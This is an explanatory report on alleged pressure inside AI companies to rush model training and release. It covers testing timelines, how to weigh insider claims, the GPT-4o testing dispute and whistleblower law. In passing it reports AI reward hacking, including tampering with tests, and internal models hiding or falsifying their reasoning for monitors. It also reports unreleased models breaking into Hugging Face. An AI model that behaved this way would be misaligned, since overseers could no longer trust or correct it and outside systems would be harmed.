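# Pressure inside AI companies to release and train models faster: the reports and the evidence

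## How a model gets from training to release, and who sets the date

Large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, come mostly from a few companies that compete closely and release new versions every few months. Since 2023, current and former staff at several of them have said that leaders set launch dates first and fitted safety work into the remaining time, or pushed for training methods that staff thought risky.

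Release pressure and training pressure are separate complaints. The first is pressure from leaders to launch a model by a certain date, whether or not staff have finished the planned checks. The second is pressure from leaders to train sooner, on a larger scale, or with methods or goals that staff consider risky. A company can have one without the other. For example, it might train a model recklessly but then spend months testing it before release.

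Most of what outsiders know about how a model gets from training to launch comes from two kinds of document that the companies write themselves: safety frameworks and system cards. A safety framework is a company's published policy on which dangers it tests for and what it must do before training or releasing a model that shows them. A system card is published with a model and reports its safety evaluations, which test whether the model can do, or tends to do, something dangerous. Frameworks began as promises without legal force, and Anthropic (2026), the maker of Claude, still called its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary when it published a third version in February. Frameworks are now starting to gain a legal role. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* serves as the company's official framework under California's frontier AI law and as a public summary of its framework under the EU's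 code of practice.

### From pretraining to launch

Pretraining is the first and largest stage, in which a model learns to predict text and other data. Companies rarely publish how long a run takes, but a reasonable guess for the largest models is weeks to a few months. A run ties up a large share of a company's chips, so the decision to start one belongs to its most senior people. They can move the start date, but once the run is under way they can do little to shorten it except add chips or stop early. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve its security and alignment (how reliably a model behaves as its developers intend). Amodei called six weeks a very substantial delay, since the leading American companies are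 rarely more than a few months apart.

Post-training covers the later stages of training, which shape how a pretrained model behaves. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), engineers first train the model on example answers written by people or other models, then use reinforcement learning (RL) to adjust it towards whichever of its attempts score higher. Teams test many small changes separately and merge the promising ones into a single candidate. Research teams run this stage day to day, and its length is easier to change than that of pretraining. OpenAI gave GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, five major updates in about a year, each with new post-training. A LessWrong commentary, *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, puts most of the training of a follow-up version at about a week.

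The knowledge of Claude Fable 5.1 ends in June 2026, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), and the company released the model on 1 September. The training, tests and review that remained after the last data collection therefore took about three months at most.

During training, engineers save copies of the model, known as snapshots, and the company later picks one to release. The published documents do not make clear who picks it or how long that takes, but the choice matters a great deal for testing. Anthropic tests several snapshots during training and bases its final risk judgement on the release candidate and the trend leading up to it. Testing early saves time and can catch problems while they are still easy to fix.

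Safety evaluations vary widely in length. Automated ones can take days. OpenAI wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) that tests over the previous few days, plus expert judgement, had left it unable to rule out the top danger level for hacking in a coming model, Astra. It released Astra on 3 September. Tests with human participants take longer, because researchers have to recruit and brief people and grade their work. In red-teaming, specialists try to draw dangerous help or behaviour out of a model. In an uplift trial, researchers compare how well people do a dangerous task with the model and without it. For one exercise on Mythos 5.1, the less restricted twin of Fable 5.1, Anthropic gave five PhD biologists, each paired with an expert in language models, 16 hours to plan a defence against an engineered crop disease. Recruitment, briefing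 and grading probably took longer than the exercise itself.

Evaluation managers can save time by running tests side by side, skipping some, or testing an earlier version of the model. Anthropic says it may skip uplift trials for models that do not push the frontier, because the results would be unlikely to change its assessment. Participants in its human-run biology and chemistry tests mostly worked with an earlier snapshot without safeguards, which the company describes as representative. Using a model without safeguards makes sense because one that refuses to answer will look less capable than it is. But according to the card's summary, Anthropic ran all of these evaluations on the final snapshot, which is hard to reconcile with the detailed pages.

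The company then reviews the model under its safety framework. At OpenAI, a group of internal leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company may not deploy a model rated "High" for danger until it has sufficiently minimised the associated risks, and a model rated "Critical" also needs safeguards during development, regardless of launch plans. The group can recommend deployment, stronger protections or a delay, but leadership makes the final decision, according to AiNews's report on the 2025 version. Anthropic had a similar arrangement in 2024, when a report on the model's capabilities went to the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer, according to *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*. Since April 2026, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees meant to be independent of the company's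 investors, can request outside review of its risk reports. Those reports cover all the company's models and follow their own schedule, so this power is not a veto over a launch.

A review can take a day or a month, depending on what the tests find. Twenty-five days after the first warning about Astra, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the safeguards were sufficient for release.

The company's leaders make the launch decision, weighing the safety results against commercial ones. OpenAI usually tries a candidate model on a small share of users first. In April 2025, some of its expert testers felt that a GPT-4o update was slightly off, but users in the trial liked it and the company shipped it. OpenAI soon described that decision as "the wrong call".

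Employees use new models internally before launch. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes alignment tests that a model must now pass before this internal use begins. Evaluation also continues after launch. OpenAI corrected Astra's health scores 19 days after release because it had found a mistake in the original set-up.

### Five meanings of "training more aggressively"

Complaints about training pressure often use some such phrase, and it can stand for at least five different things.

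When a company starts larger training runs sooner, the danger arises inside the company, before any customer sees the model. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company stopped RL on its latest models for two weeks and delayed its largest planned run while it improved the isolation of its training systems and extended its monitoring. It estimated that monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. Cutting monitoring is therefore an obvious way to free computing power for a bigger, earlier run.

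A company can also do more reinforcement learning on automatically scored tasks. If a program checks whether code passes its tests, a model can practise on millions of problems without a human grader, and it usually becomes a better programmer. It may also learn to tamper with the tests, which is a form of reward hacking, or earning a high score in training in a way the designers did not intend. OpenAI expects reward hacking to become more dangerous as models learn to break into computer systems.

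Giving more weight to user feedback changes what counts as a good answer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an honest answer scores 0.8 for quality and 0.4 for user approval, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. With 20% of the weight on approval, the honest answer scores higher overall, at 0.72 to 0.66. Raising that weight to 30% puts the flattering answer ahead, at 0.69 to 0.68, even if nobody intended to reward flattery. OpenAI believes that in its April 2025 update, a new signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings helped to weaken the main reward signal that had been limiting flattery.

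"Aggressive" can also mean fewer behavioural restrictions. Some restrictions come from training. In OpenAI's tests with prompts designed to get around its rules on hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor. Other restrictions are applied outside the model. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same trained model with different safeguards, so Anthropic could loosen some limits without retraining. That would not always be reckless, because Anthropic acknowledges that Fable 5.1's filters also block some harmless work.

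Tuning to benchmarks means choosing training data or model versions to raise scores on published tests. Scores can then rise faster than the model's ability. Test questions that leak into the training data can have a similar effect by accident. After Astra scored 100% on a public hacking benchmark, OpenAI worried about such leakage and built a new test from 20 newer security flaws. Deliberate tuning first harms customers, who get a weaker model than they expected from the scores. It becomes a safety problem when the inflated score comes from a safety evaluation.

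### An invented timetable

Suppose a company has a release candidate ready at the start of week 1 and plans six weeks of tests before launch. Then a rival announces a product, and the chief executive moves the launch up by four weeks, to the end of week 2.

| Work | Original plan | New plan |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests of abilities and behaviour | Weeks 1–2, on the release candidate | Unchanged |
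| Expert red-teaming | Weeks 1–3, on the release candidate | The three weeks before week 1, on an unfinished version |
| Uplift trial | Weeks 1–4, on the release candidate | None; staff cite the previous model's result |
| Outside evaluators | Weeks 2–4, on the release candidate | Weeks 1–3, ending a week after launch |
| Repairs and retests | Week 5 to the middle of week 6 | Week 4 to the middle of week 5, with the public already using the model |
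| Framework review | Last days of week 6 | Last days of week 2, on partial results |

The original plan has twelve weeks of testing, excluding repairs and review and counting parallel tests separately. All of it takes place before launch, on the version that ships. The new plan keeps four of those weeks, moves three to an unfinished version and one to after launch, and cuts the other four. The company could still truthfully announce that the model had gone through automated tests, expert red-teaming and outside evaluation.

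How much testers miss by examining an unfinished version depends on how the model changes before release. If the last weeks of training add little ability, the experts' findings about dangerous knowledge should carry over fairly well. Findings about behaviour carry over less reliably. For example, several changes in OpenAI's April 2025 update had each looked beneficial separately, but the company thinks that their combination may have made the model flatter users. A test on a version without the full combination could have missed the flattery.

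Losing time for repairs may matter more than losing any single test. In the original plan, staff can fix a problem found in week 3 and test again before release. Under the new plan, the public is already using the model when outside evaluators find a problem in week 3.

### When a deadline becomes a safety problem

Deadlines are normal, because a company needs dates to reserve computing power, prepare customers and stop engineers from refining a model indefinitely. The gaps between releases are currently short. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on 1 September 2026. Its successor followed ten weeks later, on 9 November, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026). Six weeks of tests on a finished model would fill more than half of such a gap, so some overlap between training and testing is hard to avoid.

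Problems start when test results can no longer change the release date. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, argued in August 2026 that the point of slowing down is to allow "enough time" to meet reasonable safety bars, however many days that takes (Axios, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026). By that standard, the Astra launch looks better than the invented launch, because worrying results delayed parts of its development and release. A sceptic can fairly answer that the company selling the model also decided when the delay had lasted long enough.

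It also matters which tests a company cuts. In May 2025 OpenAI wrote that its tests for deception and hallucination had mostly served to track progress, while its tests for direct harm by malicious users could block a launch. Dropping the former costs knowledge. Dropping the latter takes away a brake. (OpenAI promised at the time to let behavioural problems block launches too.)

Some companies meet a release date by restricting the product. Anthropic set conservative safeguards for *Claude Fable 5 Mythos 5*, launched in June 2026, so that it could release quickly. Most of the burden falls on users, who have requests refused, but this approach seems much safer than launching with untested safeguards. It works only for dangers that a filter can catch, so a model that deceives its users, or that misbehaves inside the company before launch, needs a different remedy.

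The length of the test period, which the press often reports, is fairly weak evidence by itself. OpenAI's testers had about a week for GPT-4o in 2024, and by 2025 there were reports that the company had greatly shortened its reviews since GPT-4. OpenAI replied that automated testing struck a good balance, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. That could well be true of tests a machine can run and grade, but it is less convincing for uplift trials and expert red-teaming, where the time is spent on work done by people.

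## How a report of pressure inside an AI company is assessed

Reports of pressure to release or train models faster range from a company's own account of its mistake to an unsigned forum post. They fall into four grades, according to how well an outsider can establish who is making the claim and how that person knows.

- Documented claims rest on a company's own admission, on sworn testimony, or on messages that someone has published or that reporters have seen. OpenAI's statement that it made "the wrong call" over a GPT-4o update in 2025 belongs here.
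- Named claims come publicly from an identified person who was in a position to know. Jacob Coxon made one when he resigned from Anthropic over concerns that the company and its competitors were not acting responsibly, as Huamani reported in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026).
- Anonymous claims come from unnamed people, through an outlet that says it knows who they are. Much of what newspapers have published about deadlines at AI companies is of this kind.
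- Untraced claims have no author or basis that anyone can establish. An unsigned post in 2025 about how Meta trained its Llama 4 models is an example.

The grade measures how far a reader can check a claim, not whether the claim is true. An unsigned post may be accurate, and a leaked message may show only what a manager mistakenly believed.

### Pressure, changed work and harm

A claim of pressure is easier to assess when split into three questions. Did leaders press staff to go faster or take more risk? Did the work change as a result? Did that change cause harm?

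Each question needs its own evidence. In the invented launch from the previous section, a chief executive moved the date forward by four weeks. An email from the executive would prove the pressure, but an outsider would need something like the test logs to establish that staff cut anything, since they might have borrowed people from another team and finished every test in time. Even proof that the company dropped its uplift trial would not establish harm. That would also require evidence that the trial would have found a problem, that the company would have fixed it, and that people suffered because the problem remained.

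The chance that the whole story is true is the product of the chances of each step. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reader sees a 90% chance that leaders pressed, a 60% chance that the work changed if they did, and a 20% chance that such a change caused harm. The chance of all three is then 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.2, or about 11%. Ten more sources confirming the pressure could raise that only to 12%.

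A harmful release also doesn't show by itself that a company was under pressure to move faster. OpenAI said it released the 2025 GPT-4o update because it trusted favourable user trials over its testers' doubts, and a company can make that mistake without a deadline.

### What strengthens or weakens a claim

Having many sources makes a report much more credible only if they learned of the matter separately. If five engineers heard about an order from the same colleague, their accounts add little to that colleague's.

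A source's closeness to the decision matters more, and it depends on the question. An engineer who runs evaluations can usually give a reliable account of what happened to the tests, but not of why senior leaders moved the date. Companies can also keep safety work so compartmentalised that employees do not know what their employer has promised. Named sources can have the same limits. In June 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former researcher in OpenAI's governance division, told the New York Times that the company was "recklessly racing" to build human-level AI. According to Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*, Kokotajlo's only specific complaint in the article was that "some employees believed" Microsoft had released a new version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine without proper testing. Microsoft denied it at the time. Kokotajlo was a named insider, but the complaint was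 about what other people believed had happened at another company.

Employees and executives both have motives that could shape their accounts, which is a reason to look for corroboration. A former employee may have a grievance or a job with a rival. Executives have investors to reassure, and OpenAI was preparing for a stock market listing that could value it at $1 trillion when reports about its safety staff appeared in August 2026, according to CTech's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks*. Statements deserve extra weight when they go against the speaker's interest, as when a company admits a mistake or an employee gives a warning that may lower the value of their own shares.

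Denials need close reading, because companies often deny something narrower than the accusation. Microsoft denied that the reported event happened, but when OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October 2026, it confirmed the dismissals and denied only the alleged reason, writing that they "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). Sometimes a company only lists the safety measures it has taken, without contradicting any of the accusation.

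Later documents can settle a dispute that sources could not. If staff are right that their company skipped a test, the system card should have no results for it, or results from an older version of the model. But companies write the cards, and some are inconsistent, such as the one for Fable 5.1.

### Who talks and who stays silent

The public hears mostly from unhappy staff, because contented employees rarely contact reporters and few editors would run their stories. Platformer's 2024 column, by contrast, describes broad support for OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, when the board fired him in 2023. The vast majority of employees threatened to quit unless he came back, and most seemed content after his return. The column also points out that their shares stood to be worth millions under a more commercial OpenAI, so it is hard to tell contentment from financial interest.

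Fear can also make reports understate the pressure, because employees may be afraid to speak. Woo and Palazzolo's *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking*, which relies on one unnamed person, reports that OpenAI fired two researchers in 2024 for allegedly leaking information, including one who worked on a safety team. The three researchers dismissed in 2026 said they feared that the company's messages about their departure had discouraged colleagues from disagreeing openly about safety.

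Some people at AI companies can speak frankly at less risk than others. International Business Times' *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Facing Pressure From Within* (2026), summarising an Axios report, describes pay packages in the hundreds of millions of dollars for the most sought-after researchers, along with considerable freedom to discuss their work in public. Junior evaluators and contractors probably see more of how a new deadline affects a test schedule, but they have much more to lose by talking about it.

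There seems to be no study of who speaks up at AI companies, so the number of critics is a poor guide to how many employees agree with them.

### The Axios report of November 2026

Mills (2026) drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the two companies for *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, published by Axios on 24 November. The sources said many employees no longer believed that the most powerful unreleased models could be released safely. Staff were debating whether to keep future models for internal use, and some people thought the companies should stop training new ones entirely. Others thought the problems were fixable.

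One technical worry is that more capable models are better at reward hacking, including by getting round safety measures. Another concerns the reasoning that models write out before they act, which developers have relied on reading. Sources said that the most advanced internal models sometimes hid this reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it for their monitors.

The report contains much less about leaders' conduct. Employees told Mills that they "fear executives will choose profits over safety", and several felt that executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were. These are a prediction and an impression, and the report has hardly anything about specific orders, such as which executive told which team to train or release a particular model, and by when.

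The count of "more than two dozen" sources is weak evidence of how common the view is, although it is large for an anonymous report. Suppose the two companies employ 8,000 people between them (an invented figure), 1% of them hold these fears, and a third of those would talk to a reporter. That gives about 27 sources. If half the staff held the same fears but only one in 150 of those would talk, there would also be about 27. Some of the sources were also outside the companies.

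The report is good evidence that some staff expect leaders to press them, but weak evidence that leaders had already done so. On whether the work changed, Mills writes that training practices which make models more capable but riskier are widening the gap between what the models can do and how well people can control them. This is the closest the article comes to a claim of training pressure, though the practices could have spread because researchers themselves found that they worked. On harm, Mills attributes serious incidents, including a break-in at Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, to unreleased models, but does not trace the incidents to an executive's demand.

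Neither company denied the report in its reply. An OpenAI spokesperson said that new safety requirements could slow its releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe", and pointed to a delay in pretraining. The models were still unreleased, which is some evidence that the companies had not yet given in to pressure to release them. It is not evidence about training pressure, because the danger that worried these staff arises before release.

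The claim became stronger in the headline and in later coverage. The headline on the Axios page described the models as "too powerful to ever release", which goes further than the article's text, where some insiders expect a solution. Two days later, The New Voice of Ukraine's *OpenAI and Anthropic researchers warn new AI models may be too powerful* (2026) reported that staff "accuse management" of putting the race to win above safety. In the Axios passage on executives, staff feared that their leaders would do this.

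A similar hardening may explain why some people now say that leaders in such stories demanded "more aggressive" training. No traceable report uses those words about a leader's demand at these two companies or any other large AI developer. If one turned up, the next question would be which kind of aggressive training the leader wanted.

### Did OpenAI disband its preparedness team?

In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team at the end of July. The team assessed whether the company's models could cause a catastrophe and designed ways to contain them. Other outlets, including CTech and The Next Web, repeated the story. Constantin (2026) wrote in The Next Web's article, *OpenAI preparedness team*, that no single team now had the whole picture. Both outlets relied on the Financial Times' reporting, so the three articles count as one source.

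OpenAI disputed the account the next day. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson told The Next Web. The spokesperson added that research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. Constantin added the statement to the top of the article and acknowledged that The Next Web should have sought comment before publishing. The Financial Times had not withdrawn its report at that point.

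The two accounts largely overlap. The Financial Times reported that senior staff in existing teams had taken over areas such as biology and hacking, and Constantin says this is not in dispute. Nobody appears to have lost a job. The remaining disagreement is over whether the group is still a team now that its work is split among several teams under one head of safety. OpenAI's denial could be accurate if the group kept its name and its common boss, and the Financial Times could still be right that it no longer worked as a unit. A list of members before and after July would help, as would knowing who now combines the separate findings into one judgement before a launch.

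An earlier reorganisation at OpenAI was easier to assess. In February 2026 Platformer reported, in *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*, that the company had moved the team's seven members elsewhere. The reassignment counts as a documented claim because, according to Çıtak (2026), a spokesperson confirmed that the six or seven employees would do similar work in their new roles.

The preparedness dispute is weak evidence of release pressure whichever side is right. Companies reorganise for many reasons, and OpenAI reportedly described this change as streamlining. It matters more whether the assessments got worse. OpenAI first warned about Astra about a week after the reported break-up, which suggests that the work continued. But that is OpenAI's own account, and one well-handled model does not prove that the new structure works as well as the old one. The reorganisation cannot have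 caused the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models, because the attack came first, though critics emphasised how soon afterwards the change was made.

### From secrecy terms to whistleblower law

Until 2024, departing OpenAI employees faced non-disparagement agreements, promises not to criticise a former employer. The news site Vox exposed the terms that May, and OpenAI said it was removing some of the more onerous language. In June, eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two people from Google DeepMind published an open letter arguing for a "right to warn" about AI risks. They wrote that confidentiality agreements prevented them from voicing their concerns. OpenAI replied that it valued rigorous debate and had created an anonymous hotline for staff.

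Platformer complained that the letter had few details, but acknowledged that the agreements might explain why. Claims from that period are hard to weigh because a vague accusation could come either from people with nothing specific to report or from people who could not legally report the specifics.

California has since restricted such terms. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). It applies to "frontier developers", which have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue are "large" developers with extra duties, such as publishing and following a safety framework. In January 2026 only xAI and OpenAI were publicly known to meet the computing threshold,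 according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*. The list may well have grown since.

Any employee who reasonably believes that the company has broken the law is protected when reporting it to the authorities or to a superior. This includes breaches of SB 53, such as a large developer failing to follow its own framework or making materially misleading statements about how it manages catastrophic risks. "Covered employees", who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, are also protected when they report dangers that break no law. Depending on how courts read that definition, it could cover a small safety team or a large share of the staff.

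Under the law, the danger must be specific and substantial, and it must stem from a foreseeable risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading human control. The Institute for Law & AI notes that, read literally, a risk of 49 deaths would not qualify.

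Companies may not use contracts to block protected reports, according to the text in Counsel Stack's *California § 1107.1*. Large developers must give covered employees an anonymous internal channel for reports, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and share the reports at least quarterly with officers and directors, except any accused in them. If a covered employee sues over retaliation, such as a dismissal, and shows that a protected report contributed to it, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report.

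Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticises late amendments for narrowing who is protected. The amendments excluded contractors, according to an analysis by a California State Assembly committee, and companies often use contractors for red-teaming and evaluations. Outside evaluation firms have no protection either. The state's fine for retaliation is at most $10,000, or 0.002% of the revenue of the smallest developer that the law counts as "large", although a lawsuit could cost a company far more. The Institute for Law & AI calls the protections a partial success, because employees can now report many more safety problems than before. "Illusion" seems too strong for a law that shifts the burden of proof onto the employer.

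Whether an employee can report release pressure as a violation largely depends on what the company has put in writing. If its framework promises an uplift trial for every new model and a manager cancels one to meet a launch date, any employee could report that as a breach. If the framework says only that the company *may* run a trial, cancelling it breaks no promise, and a covered employee would have to argue that the launch posed a catastrophic risk. An executive who only moves a date breaks no rule. The amendments also removed risk assessments of models in internal use from public view. Companies send summaries to a state emergency office, which keeps them confidential, so the public learns little through the law about the unreleased models in the Axios report. SB 53 doesn't protect disclosures to journalists either, so an employee who talks to Axios takes a greater legal risk than one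 who writes to California's attorney general.

Anyone professionally connected to a provider of general-purpose AI models can use the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* to report suspected violations of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. That wording seems to include contractors. People can stay anonymous while they report in any EU language, attach documents, and answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox. The Commission's AI Office should report back within three months, or six in exceptional cases, on what it has done, according to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*.

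At first the tool offered confidentiality but no general protection against retaliation. The Commission warned that employees had no legal protection if they broke a non-disclosure agreement to report a breach of the Act, and said that the EU's Whistleblower Directive would cover such reports from 2 August 2026 (Creatives Unite, *Commission launches Whistleblower Tool for AI Act*). Enforcement of the Act began on that date (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026). It is much less clear how far the directive would help an employee in San Francisco, where a European court has little power over the employer.

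## OpenAI's GPT-4o in 2024: safety tests done in about a week

OpenAI launched GPT-4o in a live webcast on 13 May 2024. Mira Murati, then the company's chief technology officer, showed a model that could respond to speech and images and translate a conversation as it happened. Google was due to present new AI features the next day at its developer conference, Google I/O.

The launch was also OpenAI's first big chance to apply its Preparedness Framework. In the summer of 2023, the company had promised the White House that it would test new models for dangers such as help with biological weapons. In October of that year, it announced a team to study catastrophic risks. The promise was voluntary, so outsiders had to rely largely on OpenAI's word that the company had kept it.

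### One week of tests

The Washington Post described the tests in July 2024, in an article that the Sun Journal reprinted. Three people familiar with the matter, who asked for anonymity because they feared retaliation, said that some members of the safety team had felt pressed to speed through the new tests to meet a May launch date set by OpenAI's leaders. "We basically failed at the process," one of them said. OpenAI had invited staff to a launch party before the testing began, and testers fitted the evaluations into a single week despite complaints from employees.

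Lindsey Held, an OpenAI spokesperson, replied that the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process", but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. Held said OpenAI had initially withheld some multimedia features to continue its safety work, and would allow more time for the process in future.

A representative of the preparedness team, who also spoke anonymously, defended the tests to the Post in more detail. The representative confirmed that they were done in a single week and called the timing "squeezed", but said that a week was enough to complete them. In April, when it became clear that time would be short, the representative agreed a "fallback plan" with Murati and other leaders. If the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. The team also held dry runs and booked human evaluators in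 several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars, so that work could start as soon as the finished model arrived. It warned the Safety Advisory Group that there would be little time to analyse the results.

The party is weaker evidence than it sounds, because companies plan parties for launches they expect to go ahead, and the employees who complained had themselves expected the model to pass. The fallback plan matters more. It meant that bad results could still change which model OpenAI released on 13 May, though probably not whether it released one. How much protection the plan gave depends on how much the two versions differed and whether hurried reviewers would have recognised an alarming result.

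The claim that the tests took a week is nearly documented, since a representative of the team that ran them confirmed it and Held's statement did not dispute it. The claim that leaders pressed staff is anonymously sourced, but Held's promise of more time next time makes it much more believable. "Failed at the process" is one anonymous person's judgement. The representative recalled the team's own verdict as "Let's not do it again," and the two accounts don't necessarily conflict, since a team can finish its tests and still think the process was bad.

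### Nine days and a disputed persuasion score

The Wall Street Journal reported on 27 September 2024 that employees were complaining of rushed launches and inadequate safety testing, according to Slashdot's summary, *Turning OpenAI Into a Real Business Is Tearing It Apart*. Four days later, Kahn, Goldman and Hays (2024) published a detailed account of the GPT-4o launch in Fortune, *Before Mira Murati's surprise exit from OpenAI*. They wrote that the Journal had reported parts of the timeline first and that several sources had independently confirmed those parts to Fortune.

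One source said that teams had only nine days for their safety assessments and worked more than 20 hours a day. The nine days and the "single week" could be the same period, counted from slightly different points. Nine 20-hour days come to 180 hours per person, or four and a half ordinary working weeks, and probably nobody kept that up throughout. Long hours could have made up for some of the missing time, but they would have left tired people checking their own work.

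The same source said safety teams pleaded with Murati for more time. Murati had sometimes delayed earlier launches at their request, but this time said the date could not change. Sources said OpenAI chose the date because it knew Google planned to preview a model with similar abilities at its conference, and wanted to draw attention away from that model. On launch day, the safety team's preliminary view was that GPT-4o was safe, but the team had not entirely finished or verified its tests.

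OpenAI denied this account and said that only its internal safety and readiness processes determine when it releases a model. That is hard to reconcile with what it had told the Post in July. If readiness alone determined the date, the company could have moved the launch and given its testers the extra time it promised them for later models. The timing is consistent with the claim about Google, but that claim is less certain because it rests on anonymous sources, who may have known the date but not all of the leaders' reasons for choosing it.

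The two reports also differ on whether the team finished the tests. The preparedness representative said it did, while Kahn and colleagues report that some testing or checking remained. Both could be right if the representative meant that every test had been run and Fortune's source was referring to checks on the results. Either way, the deadline probably changed the work, since reviewers had less time than they wanted and some verification seems to have been unfinished at launch.

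It is harder to say whether the short testing period let a dangerous model through. According to Fortune's source, a safety researcher found after the launch that GPT-4o seemed to exceed OpenAI's limit for persuasion, a model's ability to change people's minds or get them to do something. OpenAI had rated this risk "medium", which allowed release, but the researcher told colleagues that it might be "high". The company had said that it would not release a model rated "high" in any category.

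OpenAI replied that a methodological flaw in the later tests caused the higher ratings. This reply confirms that the higher ratings existed, so the dispute is over what they meant. If the researcher was right, OpenAI released a model that its own rules should have stopped, and a few more weeks of testing might have prevented the release. Under OpenAI's account, the hurried test gave the correct answer. An outsider would need to know the methods of both tests to decide who was right.

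OpenAI also argued that hundreds of millions of people had used GPT-4o safely. That is weak evidence about persuasion, because someone a chatbot has talked into a false belief is unlikely to notice and report it. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the dangers its framework covers, so later models do not need a persuasion rating before launch. Some critics singled out this change, according to Fortune (2025).

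### Jan Leike's resignation

The day after the launch, OpenAI announced that Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and its chief scientist, had resigned. Jan Leike resigned within days. The two had led the Superalignment team, which studied how to control future AI systems that might be much more capable than people. Leike wrote on X that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products."

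This claim comes from a named senior insider and concerns the company's priorities in general. Leike did not say that the GPT-4o tests were too short, and a different team ran them. The most specific complaint was that Leike's own team had sometimes struggled to get enough computing power for its research. Fortune's *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (2024) supports this, citing anonymous sources who said the company never delivered the share it had publicly promised for the work. Altman's response was conciliatory: "we have a lot more to do; we are committed to doing it." Leike then joined Anthropic, a rival, which is a reason for some caution, although the complaint about computing power doesn't depend on Leike's word alone.

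Protest against the launch seems unlikely to be the main reason Sutskever left, though the dates have led people to explain both departures that way. He had voted to remove Altman in November 2023 and, according to the Post, had been absent from the company since Altman's return.

William Saunders, a former research engineer at OpenAI, said in a podcast interview that safety work at the company had repeatedly been "rushed and not very solid" because teams had to meet product launch dates. Saunders resigned in February 2024, three months before GPT-4o came out, so the remark is about earlier products. It still makes the anonymous accounts of the May launch more plausible, because it suggests that the problem was not new.

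### From six months to a few days

OpenAI's promise of more time soon came into question. On 12 September 2024, four months after GPT-4o, the company released a preview of o1, a model designed for harder problems in logic and mathematics. A source told Kahn and colleagues that Altman had pushed to release o1 almost as soon as it was trained, largely to show potential investors that OpenAI was still ahead. Some staff thought the model was too inconsistent and not safe enough, but the company overruled the teams that objected. Weeks after launch, the post-training team was still refining o1, work it normally finishes before a release.

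Zico Kolter and Paul Nakasone, who sit on the safety committee of OpenAI's board, replied that the release "demonstrated rigorous evaluations". As board members, they were well placed to see the final results, but perhaps less well placed to know what staff had asked for and not received. The claim about Altman's motive is anonymous and seems to come from one person.

On 11 April 2025 a larger group of insiders described the same trend in the Financial Times' *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time*. Eight people familiar with the matter said that staff and outside groups had recently had just days to evaluate new models, with fewer resources than before (Investing.com's *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing*). GPT-4 was tested for six months before its 2023 release, whereas testers had days for the new o3 model (The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates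 AI development*). One current tester called the change "reckless", and some researchers said that OpenAI no longer rigorously tested whether its models could help with biological weapons (City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push*). The other outlets were repeating the Financial Times, so all of this coverage amounts to a single anonymously sourced claim.

The accounts of eight people, at least one of them still testing models, are good evidence that test periods had become much shorter. But comparing six months with a few days probably exaggerates the change, because OpenAI was still improving GPT-4 for much of those six months, while the later figure seems to describe the time testers had with a nearly finished model. OpenAI said that automation had made up for the lost time, but that would not have applied to all of the GPT-4o tests, which also needed human evaluators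 in several cities.

A company can also shorten testing by requiring fewer tests. Days after the Financial Times article, OpenAI published a new version of its framework. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, pointed out that it no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models, which are versions given extra training for a particular purpose. Fortune reported that Adler accused OpenAI of "quietly reducing its safety commitments" but was "overall happy" that it had updated the document.

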